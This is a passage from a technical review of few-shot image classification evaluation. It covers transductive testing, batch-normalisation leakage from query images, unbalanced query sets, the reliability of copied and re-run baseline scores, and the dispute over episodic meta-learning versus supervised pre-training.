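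Dropping the second sum gives the inductive version of the method. The table compares the two on mini-ImageNet after training on the 64 base classes:

| Extractor | 1-shot, inductive | 1-shot, transductive | 5-shot, inductive | 5-shot, transductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4 | 49.43 ± 0.62 | 50.46 ± 0.62 | 66.42 ± 0.53 | 66.68 ± 0.52 |
| ResNet-12 | 56.67 ± 0.62 | 62.35 ± 0.66 | 74.80 ± 0.51 | 74.53 ± 0.54 |
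| WRN-28-10 | 57.73 ± 0.62 | 65.73 ± 0.68 | 78.17 ± 0.49 | 78.40 ± 0.52 |

At 1-shot, access to the query images adds 8.0 points with WRN-28-10, 5.7 with ResNet-12 and 1.0 with Conv-4. At 5-shot it adds almost nothing. Unlabelled images help most when labelled ones are scarce, and they seem to help only if the extractor already groups the classes reasonably well.

The method's ranking depends on these gains. Dhillon and colleagues write that transductive fine-tuning beats the best earlier methods. At 1-shot, it leads MetaOptNet by 3.1 points, but the inductive version trails MetaOptNet by 4.9. The paper's table shows both versions, so readers can make the inductive comparison, but a later paper that copies only the top score would omit the difference in access to query images.

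Transductive fine-tuning can outperform inductive fine-tuning with only a few query images. With one query image per class instead of 15, and with training on all 80 classes, it scored 66.94 ± 1.55% at 1-shot, compared with 59.62 ± 0.66% for the inductive version. However, it is slow. A 1-shot task with 75 query images took 20.8 seconds, about 300 times as long as ProtoNet with the same feature extractor.

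### The hidden form: batch normalisation

A system can also use the query images together without any transductive term in its objective. Most of the extractors in few-shot research contain batch normalisation, a step that keeps the values inside the network on a common scale. For each channel, it replaces a value a with

a′ = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes μ and σ² over the current batch of images. At test time, it would normally use running averages stored during training. The original MAML code instead computes them over the query images of the test task. The prediction for one photograph then depends on which other photographs are in the query set.

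Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, drew attention to this and measured it with their own method, Reptile. Like MAML, Reptile looks for starting weights that adapt quickly. It trains on one task at a time and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. For the inductive test, Nichol and colleagues computed the batch statistics from the support images and a single query image:

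| Method | Access to other query images | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | no | 47.07 ± 0.26 | 62.74 ± 0.37 |
| Reptile | yes | 49.97 ± 0.32 | 65.99 ± 0.58 |
| MAML, published | yes | 48.70 ± 1.84 | 63.11 ± 0.92 |

Shared statistics add about three points to Reptile's accuracy, enough to move its 1-shot score from below MAML's to above it. The query set in this test contained one image of each class.

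Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TaskNorm*, ran a broader comparison with the first-order version of MAML. They trained it with several kinds of normalisation and also tested the query-based version on one query image at a time:

| Source of the statistics at test time | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| All query images together | 45.5 ± 1.8 | 59.7 ± 0.9 |
| The same network, one query image at a time | 26.9 ± 1.5 | 30.3 ± 0.7 |
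| Running averages from training | 20.1 ± 0.0 | 20.2 ± 0.2 |
| Support images only | 41.6 ± 1.6 | 58.6 ± 0.9 |
| TaskNorm | 42.4 ± 1.7 | 58.7 ± 0.9 |

TaskNorm, their own proposal, blends the statistics of the support set with those of the single image it is normalising. It learns to weight the two according to the size of the support set, because statistics from five images are noisy.

The drop from 45.5% to 26.9% shows how badly this MAML would do in an application where photographs arrive one at a time. It overstates the advantage of shared statistics in a benchmark, because the network was trained with them and tested without them. The comparison with TaskNorm is fairer, since that network was trained and tested under the same conditions. There the advantage is 3.1 points for 1-shot, where the confidence intervals overlap, and 1.0 for 5-shot. Each score comes from a single training run,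 and Bronskill and colleagues report the best of ten adaptation steps on the test tasks, which raises all the scores somewhat.

ProtoNet did not benefit from access to the query images. At 1-shot, it scored 45.9% with normalisation statistics from the query images and 47.8% with running averages. Bronskill and colleagues suggest that normalisation matters less for ProtoNet because it takes no gradient steps at test time. However, ProtoNet reached only 43.2% with TaskNorm, so requiring the same normalisation for every method would put some at a disadvantage. On Meta-Dataset, where support sets hold up to 500 images, TaskNorm ranked above query-based normalisation for both ProtoNet and CNAPs, a method that generates task-specific parts of the network.

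The leak affects any table that lists MAML's 48.70% beside ProtoNet's 49.42% without a note. Bronskill and colleagues found that papers rarely mention this use of the query images, and argue that researchers must label transductive methods as transductive.

### Why balanced query sets help

In a standard task, every class has exactly 15 query images. A transductive classifier can use this fact, unlike an inductive one. If it provisionally assigns 25 query images to class A and 8 to class B, some of those in A must be misclassified, and it can move the most doubtful ones. In an application, nobody would know the class sizes before labelling the images.

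Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, show how two leading methods build in this assumption. PT-MAP fills in a table of probabilities with a row for each query image and a column for each class, and it forces all the columns to have the same total. TIM minimises entropy, much as Dhillon and colleagues do. Entropy alone has a trivial minimum in which every image confidently goes to the same class, so TIM adds a term that rewards a high entropy of the average prediction. If p̂ is the average prediction over the query set and u gives each of the K classes the probability 1/K, then

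H(p̂) = log K − KL(p̂ ‖ u),

where KL measures how far p̂ is from u. The term prevents the trivial solution, but it also pulls the predicted class sizes towards equality.

Veilleux and colleagues remove the regularity by drawing new class proportions at random for each task. They draw five numbers from a Gamma distribution and divide each by their sum, which gives proportions that follow a Dirichlet distribution. They then multiply the proportions by 75 and round to whole images. The classes approach equal size as the parameter a grows. Each class has 15 query images on average, with a standard deviation of about nine at the value used in the test, a = 2.

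The table shows 5-way results on mini-ImageNet with ResNet-18, averaged over 10,000 tasks. "Entropy-min" is the method of Dhillon and colleagues. SimpleShot is an inductive method that compares query images with class averages, and its accuracy is about the same in both tests.

| Method | 1-shot, balanced | 1-shot, unbalanced | 5-shot, balanced | 5-shot, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-MAP | 76.9 | 60.1 | 85.3 | 67.1 |
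| TIM | 71.8 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 79.8 |
| LaplacianShot | 70.1 | 65.4 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| BD-CSPN | 69.4 | 67.0 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| Entropy-min | 63.6 | 58.5 | 82.1 | 74.8 |
| MAML | 51.4 | 47.6 | 69.5 | 64.5 |
| SimpleShot (inductive) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |

PT-MAP leads the balanced 1-shot test by five points but falls below SimpleShot in the unbalanced one. In the unbalanced 5-shot test, it is 13 points behind SimpleShot. If a task's five classes have 35, 18, 12, 7 and 3 query images, a classifier that assigns 15 images to each class can get at most 52 of the 75 right, or 69%. Averaged over tasks drawn with a = 2, this limit is about 76%, however good the features are, which helps explain PT-MAP's drop. PT-MAP works with probabilities, so it can exceed the limit, but its accuracy hardly improves with more labels and reaches only 70.4% with 20 support images per class.

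Entropy-min loses 5.1 and 7.3 points even though its objective has no balance term. One likely reason is that large groups of query images dominate the entropy updates, which then assign images from small classes to those groups. MAML's drops in accuracy are consistent with its use of batch statistics, which shift when half of the images come from one class.

Transductive testing keeps some of its benefit on the unbalanced tasks. TIM, LaplacianShot and BD-CSPN still beat SimpleShot by 2.4 to 4.3 points at 1-shot. At 5-shot, LaplacianShot leads by 1.5 points, BD-CSPN matches SimpleShot and TIM falls slightly behind it. Veilleux and colleagues also propose α-TIM, which replaces TIM's entropy terms with a version that handles unequal class sizes better. It scored 67.4% at 1-shot and 82.5% at 5-shot on the unbalanced tasks.

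### When transductive access is realistic

Some users have all their images before they need any of them classified. A biologist with a season of camera-trap photographs, for example, can label a few per species and classify the rest together. *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) makes this case for transductive methods, but also warns that benchmark query sets are unusually convenient, with fewer than 100 images, typically from five classes. Seven of the best transductive methods lost accuracy on the paper's more realistic query sets.

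Transductive access is unrealistic when each photograph needs an immediate answer, as in a phone app that identifies plants. Pooling query images can also be unacceptable when they belong to different people, because one person's result would depend on another's images. Bronskill and colleagues give both streaming and privacy as reasons to prefer inductive methods.

Whether it is fair to compare transductive and inductive methods on a benchmark depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. Veilleux and colleagues stress that both kinds of method receive the same support and query images, with no extra unlabelled data. Bronskill and colleagues object that a transductive method has more information when it makes each prediction. Both statements are true. The transductive score is the relevant one for a user who has a complete collection of photographs to classify, provided that the test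 does not also reveal the class sizes. However, comparing a transductive score with an inductive one is misleading as evidence that one method learns more from the labelled images than the other.

Labels for transductive and inductive methods have become more precise, though not uniform. Nichol and colleagues added "+ Transduction" to the names in their results tables, and Veilleux and colleagues list the two kinds of method separately, with MAML among the transductive ones. *Prototypes-oriented Transductive Few-shot Learning with Conditional Transport* (2023) treats transductive testing with unbalanced classes as a separate setting. The word "inductive" can still mislead, because Kravets and colleagues used it in 2025 for tests on classes that a model has unlearned. Readers therefore still have to check how a method labelled "inductive" uses the query images, including which images supply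 its batch normalisation statistics.

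## Re-implemented baselines and the dispute over meta-learning

Researchers who propose a new few-shot method can compare it with older methods by copying published scores or by re-running the older methods themselves. Copying brings in every difference in extractor, training recipe and test protocol described above. Re-running removes many of these differences, but the new implementation may be worse than the original. When researchers carefully re-ran simple baselines, some scored much higher than they had in earlier papers. This started a dispute over whether few-shot classifiers need meta-learning (here meaning episodic training).

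### How copied scores mislead

Comparison tables often give MatchingNet's 1-shot accuracy as 43.56%. Chen and colleagues trace this number to Ravi and Larochelle, who ran MatchingNet on their own version of mini-ImageNet, so the score treated as the original comes from another group's re-run. Chen and colleagues got 48.14% when they ran the method themselves, but both *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* and *Meta-Baseline* still listed 43.56% a year later. ProtoNet leads MatchingNet by almost six points at 1-shot in the copied scores, while MatchingNet is slightly ahead in Chen and colleagues' own runs. A small gap is more plausible, because the two methods are nearly identical with one support image per class.

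Copying also introduces mistakes. *Meta-Baseline* lists ProtoNet with Conv-4 at 48.70 ± 1.84% and 63.11 ± 0.92%, which are MAML's published scores and intervals. ProtoNet's published 5-shot score is 68.20%, about five points higher. Copying can also omit the conditions under which a score was obtained. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* marks LEO's 61.76% as coming from training on the base and validation classes together, while *Meta-Baseline* lists the same score without the mark.

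Even a correctly copied score may come from a much weaker feature extractor. In the main mini-ImageNet table of *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, 12 of the 23 competing scores come from four-layer networks, whereas the paper's method, RFS-simple, uses ResNet-12. The table lists each network, but a reader who looks only at the accuracies will overestimate RFS-simple's advantage.

### What a re-run has to show

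A trustworthy re-run has two steps. Researchers first run the older method with its original extractor, training tasks, base classes and test protocol, and check that they get the published score. They then run it under the settings shared by all methods in the comparison, and report both results. Without the first step, they can't tell whether a low score means that the method does badly under the shared settings or that the new code has a bug.

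Reported 1-shot scores for ProtoNet with ResNet-12 vary by more than five points. Snell and colleagues tested ProtoNet with Conv-4, so there is no original ResNet-12 score to reproduce. *Meta-Baseline* got 53.81% from its own run, Li and colleagues got 57.10% with LibFewShot, and the MetaOptNet paper reports 59.25%. *Meta-Baseline* reports that its method beats ProtoNet by more than nine points, but the lead would be 6.1 points over LibFewShot's ProtoNet and 3.9 over MetaOptNet's. At 5-shot, *Meta-Baseline*'s ProtoNet scores higher than LibFewShot's, 75.68% against 74.20%, so a bad implementation doesn't fully explain its low 1-shot score. The networks also differ in width.

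A reproduced baseline must match the original result more closely when the new method's claimed lead is small. A one-point error hardly matters if the lead is ten points, but it can create or hide a lead of one point.

### Two sets of reproductions

Chen and colleagues published a check of this kind for Conv-4 on mini-ImageNet:

| Method | 1-shot, published | 1-shot, re-run | 5-shot, published | 5-shot, re-run |
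|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline, no augmentation | 41.08 | 36.35 | 51.04 | 54.50 |
| MatchingNet | 43.56 | 48.14 | 55.31 | 63.48 |
| ProtoNet, 30-way or 20-way training | 49.42 | 47.74 | 68.20 | 66.68 |
| MAML, first-order | 48.07 | 46.47 | 63.15 | 62.71 |
| RelationNet | 50.44 | 49.31 | 65.32 | 66.60 |

"A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification" concludes that its re-runs fall at most two points short of the published scores. This holds for the four episodic methods, but the plain baseline falls 4.7 points short at 1-shot.

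When Chen and colleagues re-implemented the episodic methods, they trained them all with the same optimiser and augmentation, multiplied MatchingNet's cosine similarities by a constant, and replaced part of RelationNet's loss to speed up training. MatchingNet then scored 4.6 points higher at 1-shot and 8.2 points higher at 5-shot than Ravi and Larochelle had reported. The gain shows that MatchingNet is a stronger competitor when it is better trained, but it is not evidence that Ravi and Larochelle made an error.

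A tolerance of two points is too wide for some of the rankings. RelationNet's published 1-shot lead over ProtoNet is only one point, so two re-runs that each land within two points of the original could easily reverse it. The tolerance is good enough for larger leads. If a new method led a re-run ProtoNet by five points, a shortfall of one or two points in the re-run could not explain the whole lead.

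Li and colleagues kept the two steps apart. Before their shared-settings comparison, they ran the methods in LibFewShot with each paper's own settings, although a few runs include a training or test technique that the original paper did not use. Of the 24 re-runs with a published 1-shot score, 18 come within two points of it, but only 10 come within one. Nine of the re-runs are:

| Method | Extractor | 1-shot, published | 1-shot, re-run | 5-shot, published | 5-shot, re-run |
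|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | ResNet-18 | 51.75 | 51.18 | 74.27 | 74.05 |
| RFS-simple | ResNet-12 | 62.02 | 62.80 | 79.64 | 79.57 |
| ProtoNet | Conv-4 | 46.14 | 46.30 | 65.77 | 66.24 |
| RelationNet | Conv-4 | 50.44 | 51.75 | 65.32 | 66.77 |
| MAML | Conv-4, 32 filters | 48.70 | 47.41 | 63.11 | 65.24 |
| R2D2 | Conv-4, modified | 51.80 | 55.53 | 68.40 | 70.79 |
| CAN | ResNet-12 | 63.85 | 66.62 | 79.44 | 78.96 |
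| DN4 | ResNet-12, narrow | 54.37 | 57.76 | 74.44 | 77.57 |
| LEO | WRN-28-10 | 61.76 | 55.89 | 77.59 | 70.55 |

LEO is the method that LibFewShot most clearly fails to reproduce. The re-run falls 5.9 points short of the published score at 1-shot and 7.0 at 5-shot. Part of the gap may come from the training data, because the published score used all 80 base and validation classes, while LibFewShot's standard split trains on 64. The extra classes add 1.6 points to RFS-simple at 1-shot and at most 2.4 to the methods that Dhillon and colleagues tested. A similar gain for LEO would leave at least three points unexplained, and LEO's sensitivity to its settings may account for some of that remainder.

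By contrast, DN4's re-run 1-shot score is 3.4 points above the published 54.37%. Anyone who copies the published score is comparing a new method with a weaker version of DN4 than the one freely available in LibFewShot.

### Weak points of re-runs

A method can score low because the re-run was poor. In LibFewShot's main comparison, LEO with ResNet-12 scores 69.99% at 5-shot, six points below the plain baseline. This result is weak evidence against LEO's elaborate training, because Li and colleagues could not reproduce LEO under its own settings.

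A re-implementation that matches the original results with one extractor may fall short with another. LibFewShot reproduces RFS-simple well with ResNet-12, but with Conv-4 it gets only 47.97% at 1-shot and 65.88% at 5-shot, while *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* reports 55.25% and 71.56% with the same kind of four-layer network. LibFewShot's reproduction table does not include this combination. The difference changes the 5-shot ranking, because LibFewShot's ProtoNet scores 68.56%, which is above the re-run of RFS-simple but below the original. LibFewShot's finding that supervised methods trail with small extractors may therefore be largely due to its shared recipe.

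Unequal tuning is harder to detect. Researchers have much more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* (Laenen and Bertinetto, 2020) shows how much tuning can matter for ProtoNet. Laenen and Bertinetto varied the number of classes, support images and query images in the training tasks while keeping the total number of images per batch fixed. On the validation classes of CIFAR-FS, the best 1-shot setting with 16 images per class scored about four points below the worst setting with eight, and the best with 32 scored about ten points below it. Their search also found better settings than the ones Snell and colleagues had used. A group that re-ran ProtoNet with the first settings it tried could therefore beat it by several points without having a better method.

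Re-implementers also depend on details that papers leave out. Li and colleagues complain that many papers mention important training techniques only briefly or not at all. For example, MAML uses query images for batch normalisation, and someone who re-implemented it from a paper's description could easily leave this out and get a lower score. Without the original code, nobody can tell whether a failed reproduction is due to the new code, an undocumented setting or an error in the first result.

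### The case for pre-training and a simple classifier

The dispute over meta-learning began with Baseline++, a supervised method that uses a cosine classifier in both pre-training and testing. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on mini-ImageNet, with Conv-4 and one support image, Baseline++ scored 48.24%, about one point below RelationNet, the best episodic method. On 5-shot tasks with birds, Baseline++ had the highest score, 79.34%, and beat RelationNet by 1.5 points.

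*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* makes the stronger claim that good features matter more than sophisticated meta-learning algorithms. Its evidence is the performance of RFS-simple, which fits a logistic regression classifier to features from an extractor trained with supervised learning. The fairest comparison in the paper is with MetaOptNet, which uses the same ResNet-12 architecture but trains episodically.

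| Benchmark | RFS-simple, 1-shot | MetaOptNet, 1-shot | RFS-simple, 5-shot | MetaOptNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 62.02 | 62.64 | 79.64 | 78.63 |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 69.74 | 65.99 | 84.41 | 81.56 |
| CIFAR-FS | 71.5 | 72.6 | 86.0 | 84.3 |
| FC100 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 59.1 | 55.5 |

RFS-simple wins six of the eight comparisons. It loses on 1-shot mini-ImageNet, where only the version with self-distillation wins. On Meta-Dataset, RFS-simple averages 68.0%, seven points more than the average of the best earlier results on each of the ten test datasets. This comparison is demanding because no single earlier method achieved all ten of those results.

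The paper also claims to beat other methods that use the same four-layer network. At 1-shot, its method scores 55.25%, level with the best copied score of 55.22%. At 5-shot, it scores 71.56%, below the 72.34% of another method, GCR.

Two further experiments suggest why ordinary pre-training works. In one, a shared extractor was trained on many separate classification problems, each with its own output layer, instead of on all the base classes at once. This lowered 1-shot accuracy from 62.02% to 58.53%, so learning to distinguish each class from all the others, which 5-way training tasks do not require, seems to produce better features. In the other, a ResNet-50 trained on the base images without labels scored 73.87% at 5-shot, against 73.81% for one trained with labels, though labels still improved 1-shot accuracy by 1.5 points.

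A simple baseline still needs a well-chosen classifier. With RFS-simple's extractor and unscaled vectors, a nearest-neighbour rule scores 56.29% at 1-shot and 69.96% at 5-shot. *Meta-Baseline*, with a narrower ResNet-12, reports the same 56.29% at 1-shot for a nearest-class-mean rule, but 78.93% at 5-shot. The two rules are identical when each class has one support image. With five, averaging reduces the effect of unusual images, which probably explains most of the nine-point gap. A paper's "nearest-neighbour baseline" may use either rule.

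### Keeping the distances and dropping the episodes

RFS-simple differs from ProtoNet in its loss, its batches and its classifier, so its success does not show that episodes are the problem. Laenen and Bertinetto ran a more targeted test, which kept ProtoNet's principle of pulling images of the same class together but changed how training uses each batch.

An episode divides its images into support and query sets and compares only across the divide. Suppose it has w classes with n support and m query images each. It then uses wmn pairs of images from the same class and w(w − 1)mn pairs from different classes. Without the division, the same images would give w(m + n)(m + n − 1)/2 same-class pairs and w(w − 1)(m + n)²/2 different-class pairs. For ProtoNet's 5-shot training, with 20 classes, 5 support images and 15 query images, the numbers are:

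| Pairs in one batch of 400 images | With episodes | Without episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 1,500 | 3,800 |
| Different classes | 28,500 | 76,000 |

To use all the pairs, Laenen and Bertinetto trained with an older method, Neighbourhood Component Analysis (NCA). For each image i with feature vector zᵢ, it computes

pᵢ = Σ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) / Σ exp(−‖zᵢ − zₖ‖²),

where j runs over the other images of the same class in the batch and k over all the other images. Training minimises the average of −log pᵢ. The loss is low when an image's neighbours belong to its own class, much as in MatchingNet, but every image now serves as both a query and a support image.

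NCA, ProtoNet and MatchingNet all used the same ResNet-12 and were tested with the same classifiers. Each configuration was trained three times, with 10,000 test tasks per run. NCA scored higher than every episodic configuration of ProtoNet and MatchingNet on the CIFAR-FS validation classes, at batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512 images, and the trend was the same on mini-ImageNet. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain NCA's higher scores, because the settings for ProtoNet and MatchingNet were chosen by a search, while NCA had only the batch size to set.

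Laenen and Bertinetto conclude that training in episodes has much the same effect as discarding pairs of images at random. They limit this claim to methods that only compare distances, and for those methods it is convincing. MAML uses the support set to update the network's weights, so it needs some division between images to adapt on and images to test on.

### Novel classes from another dataset

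Chen and colleagues gave the pre-training side another argument by training on mini-ImageNet and testing on birds. Li and colleagues later ran a similar test with ResNet-12, smaller images and a different split of the bird classes. The 5-way 5-shot accuracies were:

| Method | Training | Chen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Li and colleagues, ResNet-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | supervised | 65.57 | 68.79 |
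| Baseline++ | supervised | 62.04 | 57.60 |
| RFS-simple | supervised | – | 65.53 |
| SKD-GEN0 | supervised, with rotation prediction | – | 72.71 |
| ProtoNet | episodic | 62.02 | 67.73 |
| RelationNet | episodic | 57.71 | 53.49 |
| MatchingNet | episodic | 53.07 | – |
| MAML | episodic | 51.34 | – |
| MTL | both | – | 66.39 |

In the first study, the plain baseline beats every episodic method by at least 3.5 points. In the second, it still beats them, but it leads ProtoNet by only 1.1 points, and ProtoNet beats both RFS-simple and Baseline++. Supervised training alone therefore does not guarantee good transfer.

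Test-time adaptation explains part of the first result. The baseline fits its classifier to the new bird classes for 100 steps, while MAML normally takes only a few. When Chen and colleagues let MAML take 100 steps too, and gave MatchingNet a newly fitted classifier, both improved markedly on the birds. They conclude that the two methods had scored lower because they adapted too little, and that the methods' features were better than the first scores suggested.

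LibFewShot also tests on dogs and cars. On dogs, MTL and RENet, which combine episodic training with global labels, beat the plain baseline by about two points at 5-shot. On cars, the baseline scores highest, at 50.72%. But Li and colleagues list the same score for a baseline trained on tiered-ImageNet, so one of the two may be a copying error.

### The case for adding episodic training

Defenders of meta-learning reply that pre-training and episodic training can be combined. *Meta-Baseline* starts with a supervised extractor and classifies images by their cosine similarity to each class mean. It then trains the extractor further on few-shot tasks from the base classes, using the same rule but multiplying the similarities by a learned scale. The table shows accuracy before and after this second stage. ImageNet-800 is a larger benchmark with 800 base and 200 novel classes.

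| Benchmark | Extractor | 1-shot, before | 1-shot, after | 5-shot, before | 5-shot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | ResNet-12 | 58.91 | 63.17 | 77.76 | 79.26 |
| Tiered-ImageNet | ResNet-12 | 68.07 | 68.62 | 83.74 | 83.74 |
| ImageNet-800 | ResNet-18 | 83.51 | 86.39 | 94.82 | 94.82 |
| ImageNet-800 | ResNet-50 | 86.07 | 89.70 | 96.14 | 96.14 |

The 1-shot gains are real but uneven, and at 5-shot only mini-ImageNet improves. The identical 5-shot scores in the other three rows would be expected if the episodic stage never improved on the pre-trained model and the selection procedure kept that model. The size of the mini-ImageNet gain is also uncertain. A later table in the same paper, based on a fixed set of 800 test tasks, gives 1-shot scores of 60.58% before the episodic stage and 63.33% after it, a gain of 2.8 points instead of 4.3.

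Some of the accuracy gained through episodic training can also be gained without it. When *Meta-Baseline* used squared distance instead of cosine similarity, its second, episodic stage raised 1-shot accuracy from 56.29% to 60.19%. Switching the pre-trained model to cosine similarity, with no episodic training, gave 60.58%. Testing only squared distance would therefore have made the gain appear to require episodic training.

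Episodic training without pre-training did much worse. The table compares the two on new images of the base classes and on the novel classes:

| Training | Base classes, 1-shot | Novel classes, 1-shot | Base classes, 5-shot | Novel classes, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, then episodes | 86.42 | 63.33 | 93.54 | 80.02 |
| Episodes only | 86.74 | 58.54 | 94.47 | 74.95 |

The network trained only on episodes is slightly better at few-shot tasks with the training classes and about five points worse with new classes. Overfitting to the training photographs can't explain this, because the tests on the training classes also used new photographs. *Meta-Baseline* describes it as overfitting to the training classes.

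If that is right, episodic training should help more when the novel classes resemble the base classes. *Meta-Baseline* tested this on tiered-ImageNet, whose base and novel classes come from different broad categories. Splitting the classes again at random made the two groups more alike. The 1-shot gain from the episodic stage then rose from 1.5 to 4.2 points with 64 base classes, and from 0.8 to 2.8 points with all the base classes.

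On Meta-Dataset, adding an episodic stage after pre-training on eight of the datasets raised accuracy on some test datasets and lowered it on others. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 89.4% on Omniglot and from 69.8% to 81.7% on aircraft, but fell from 69.3% to 59.5% on traffic signs and from 53.1% to 43.6% on MSCOCO, neither of which was in the training data. The average over all ten test datasets was 68.25% both with and without the episodic stage.

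Li and colleagues also defend episodic training. Starting from RFS-simple's extractor, they continued training with three episodic methods and reached 1-shot accuracies of 63.56% with ProtoNet, 63.02% with DN4 and 62.04% with R2D2. They compare these with 60.64%, which they call RFS-simple's score, but their results table lists 60.64% for a nearest-neighbour rule on the same extractor and 61.61% for RFS-simple's logistic regression.

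ProtoNet's gain of 2.9 points over the nearest-neighbour rule measures the combined effect of the second stage and its new augmentation. For choosing between complete methods, the relevant comparison is with 61.61%, which leaves gains of 2.0 points for ProtoNet, 1.4 for DN4 and 0.4 for R2D2. A cleaner test would continue the supervised training for as long as the second stage, with the same new augmentation.

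They conclude that episodic training is necessary, especially after pre-training. Their main comparison does not show that it is necessary, because SKD-GEN0 has the highest 5-shot score with ResNet-12 and uses no episodes. Its rotation prediction does give it an advantage that the other methods lack.

### Effect sizes and dataset diversity

In 2023, Miranda and colleagues questioned the case for pre-training by comparing it with MAML on 21 few-shot benchmarks. In each comparison, they used the same architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule for both methods and trained until the training loss levelled off. At test time, they froze the pre-trained network and fitted a new final layer to the support set, while MAML adapted with 5 or 10 gradient steps.

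They measured the difference with Cohen's d, an effect size that divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results:

d = (mean accuracy of pre-training − mean accuracy of MAML) / pooled standard deviation.

On mini-ImageNet, pre-training scored 71.9% and first-order MAML with 5 steps scored 68.5%. The standard deviation of accuracy across tasks was about 8 points, so the effect size d, which is the difference in accuracy divided by the standard deviation, is roughly 3.4/8, or 0.4. Miranda and colleagues chose d because it does not grow with the number of test tasks, whereas even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough tasks.

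With a standard deviation of 8 points, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is a difference of 1.6 points. Statisticians conventionally call an effect of this size small, but it is larger than the improvement many few-shot papers report.

Miranda and colleagues then grouped the benchmarks by diversity. For each task, they fit the last layer of a fixed network and recorded, as a vector, how strongly each of the network's weights affects its predictions. A benchmark's diversity is the average cosine distance between the vectors of two random tasks. They set the threshold between low and high diversity at 0.146, roughly the average, which puts mini-ImageNet, at 0.119, in the low-diversity group. Nearly all the high-diversity benchmarks combine several datasets.

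They counted a result as a win if the gap exceeded one point after scaling:

| Benchmarks | Pre-training wins | MAML wins | No difference | Average d where one side won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09 |
| High diversity | 6 | 18 | 18 | −0.11 |

From this, Miranda and colleagues conclude that, on average, pre-training is better when diversity is low and MAML is better when it is high, though both effects are small. The average for low diversity is near zero because large differences cancel out. The next table gives the results for the full version of MAML with 10 steps, in order of diversity. Delaunay is a collection of abstract art.

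| Benchmark | Diversity | Pre-training (%) | MAML (%) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.106 | 75.3 | 80.9 | −0.63 |
| FC100 | 0.107 | 43.2 | 48.9 | −0.64 |
| Aircraft | 0.110 | 57.6 | 66.7 | −0.91 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.119 | 72.1 | 73.2 | −0.13 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.120 | 78.5 | 85.7 | −1.04 |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 0.124 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 0.77 |
| Delaunay | 0.128 | 73.4 | 66.5 | 0.79 |
| Textures | 0.129 | 60.0 | 51.9 | 1.02 |
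| Flowers | 0.138 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 0.47 |

MAML performs better on the five least diverse benchmarks and pre-training performs better on the four most diverse, which is the opposite of the pattern that Miranda and colleagues propose. Nine benchmarks are too few to establish the opposite pattern, but they make it doubtful that diversity determines which method performs better. The evidence from the high-diversity group is also weak. When Miranda and colleagues compared confidence intervals on five of the combined datasets, eight of ten comparisons showed no difference and two favoured MAML.

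The experiment also falls short of the first requirement for a re-run. Miranda and colleagues say they used the ResNet-12 from *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, but their network has 1.4 million parameters and the original has about 12.4 million. Their pre-trained model scored about 72% on mini-ImageNet. RFS-simple's published scores are 62.02% at 1-shot and 79.64% at 5-shot, so the re-run appears much weaker than the published method. The comparison is even-handed because both methods used the small network, but the result may not hold for the larger one.

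MAML also adapts the whole network at test time, while the pre-trained extractor stays frozen. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network improved most extractors, so some of MAML's wins may come from its adaptation rather than from episodic training. Comparing MAML with a pre-trained network that is also fine-tuned would separate the two effects.

Miranda and colleagues defend comparing pre-training only with MAML by pointing out that one counterexample refutes the claim that pre-training beats every meta-learning method. MAML's seven-point lead on birds is such a counterexample, at least for this network, but it does not refute the weaker claim that pre-training is usually the better starting point.

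### Which disagreements remain

Much of the early dispute came from differences in protocol. MatchingNet looked obsolete because of a score copied from earlier work, and ProtoNet's deficit with ResNet-12 varies by more than five points depending on which re-run is used. The plain baseline's lead on bird images shrank when other researchers repeated the test. With Conv-4, supervised training loses to episodic training in some researchers' results for RFS-simple but not in others'.

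The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Laenen and Bertinetto reject episodic training for distance-based methods trained from scratch, and *Meta-Baseline* also found that it gave worse results on novel classes when used from scratch. *Meta-Baseline* and LibFewShot defend episodic training as a second stage, which the NCA experiment did not test. On mini-ImageNet, the evidence suggests that this second stage adds about two to four points at 1-shot with a class-mean rule, and much less at 5-shot.

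It is still unclear what determines when episodes help. *Meta-Baseline* points to the similarity between base and novel classes, while Miranda and colleagues point to the diversity of the tasks. The first explanation has better experimental support, because shuffling tiered-ImageNet changed the similarity while keeping the same pool of images. It also fits MAML winning on birds and aircraft, where all the classes are alike, and losing on tiered-ImageNet. But it does not fit MAML losing on flowers or winning on FC100, whose base and novel classes come from different categories.

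Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested related questions on large extractors pre-trained on outside data. In the 2026 benchmark of pre-trained image and text models described earlier, simple fine-tuning beat all the specialised methods compared, which is consistent with the case for good features and simple adaptation. But the models' pre-training data probably included many of the test classes, so these results cannot show how best to train an extractor on 64 base classes.

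## What the confidence interval measures, and how paired tests compare methods

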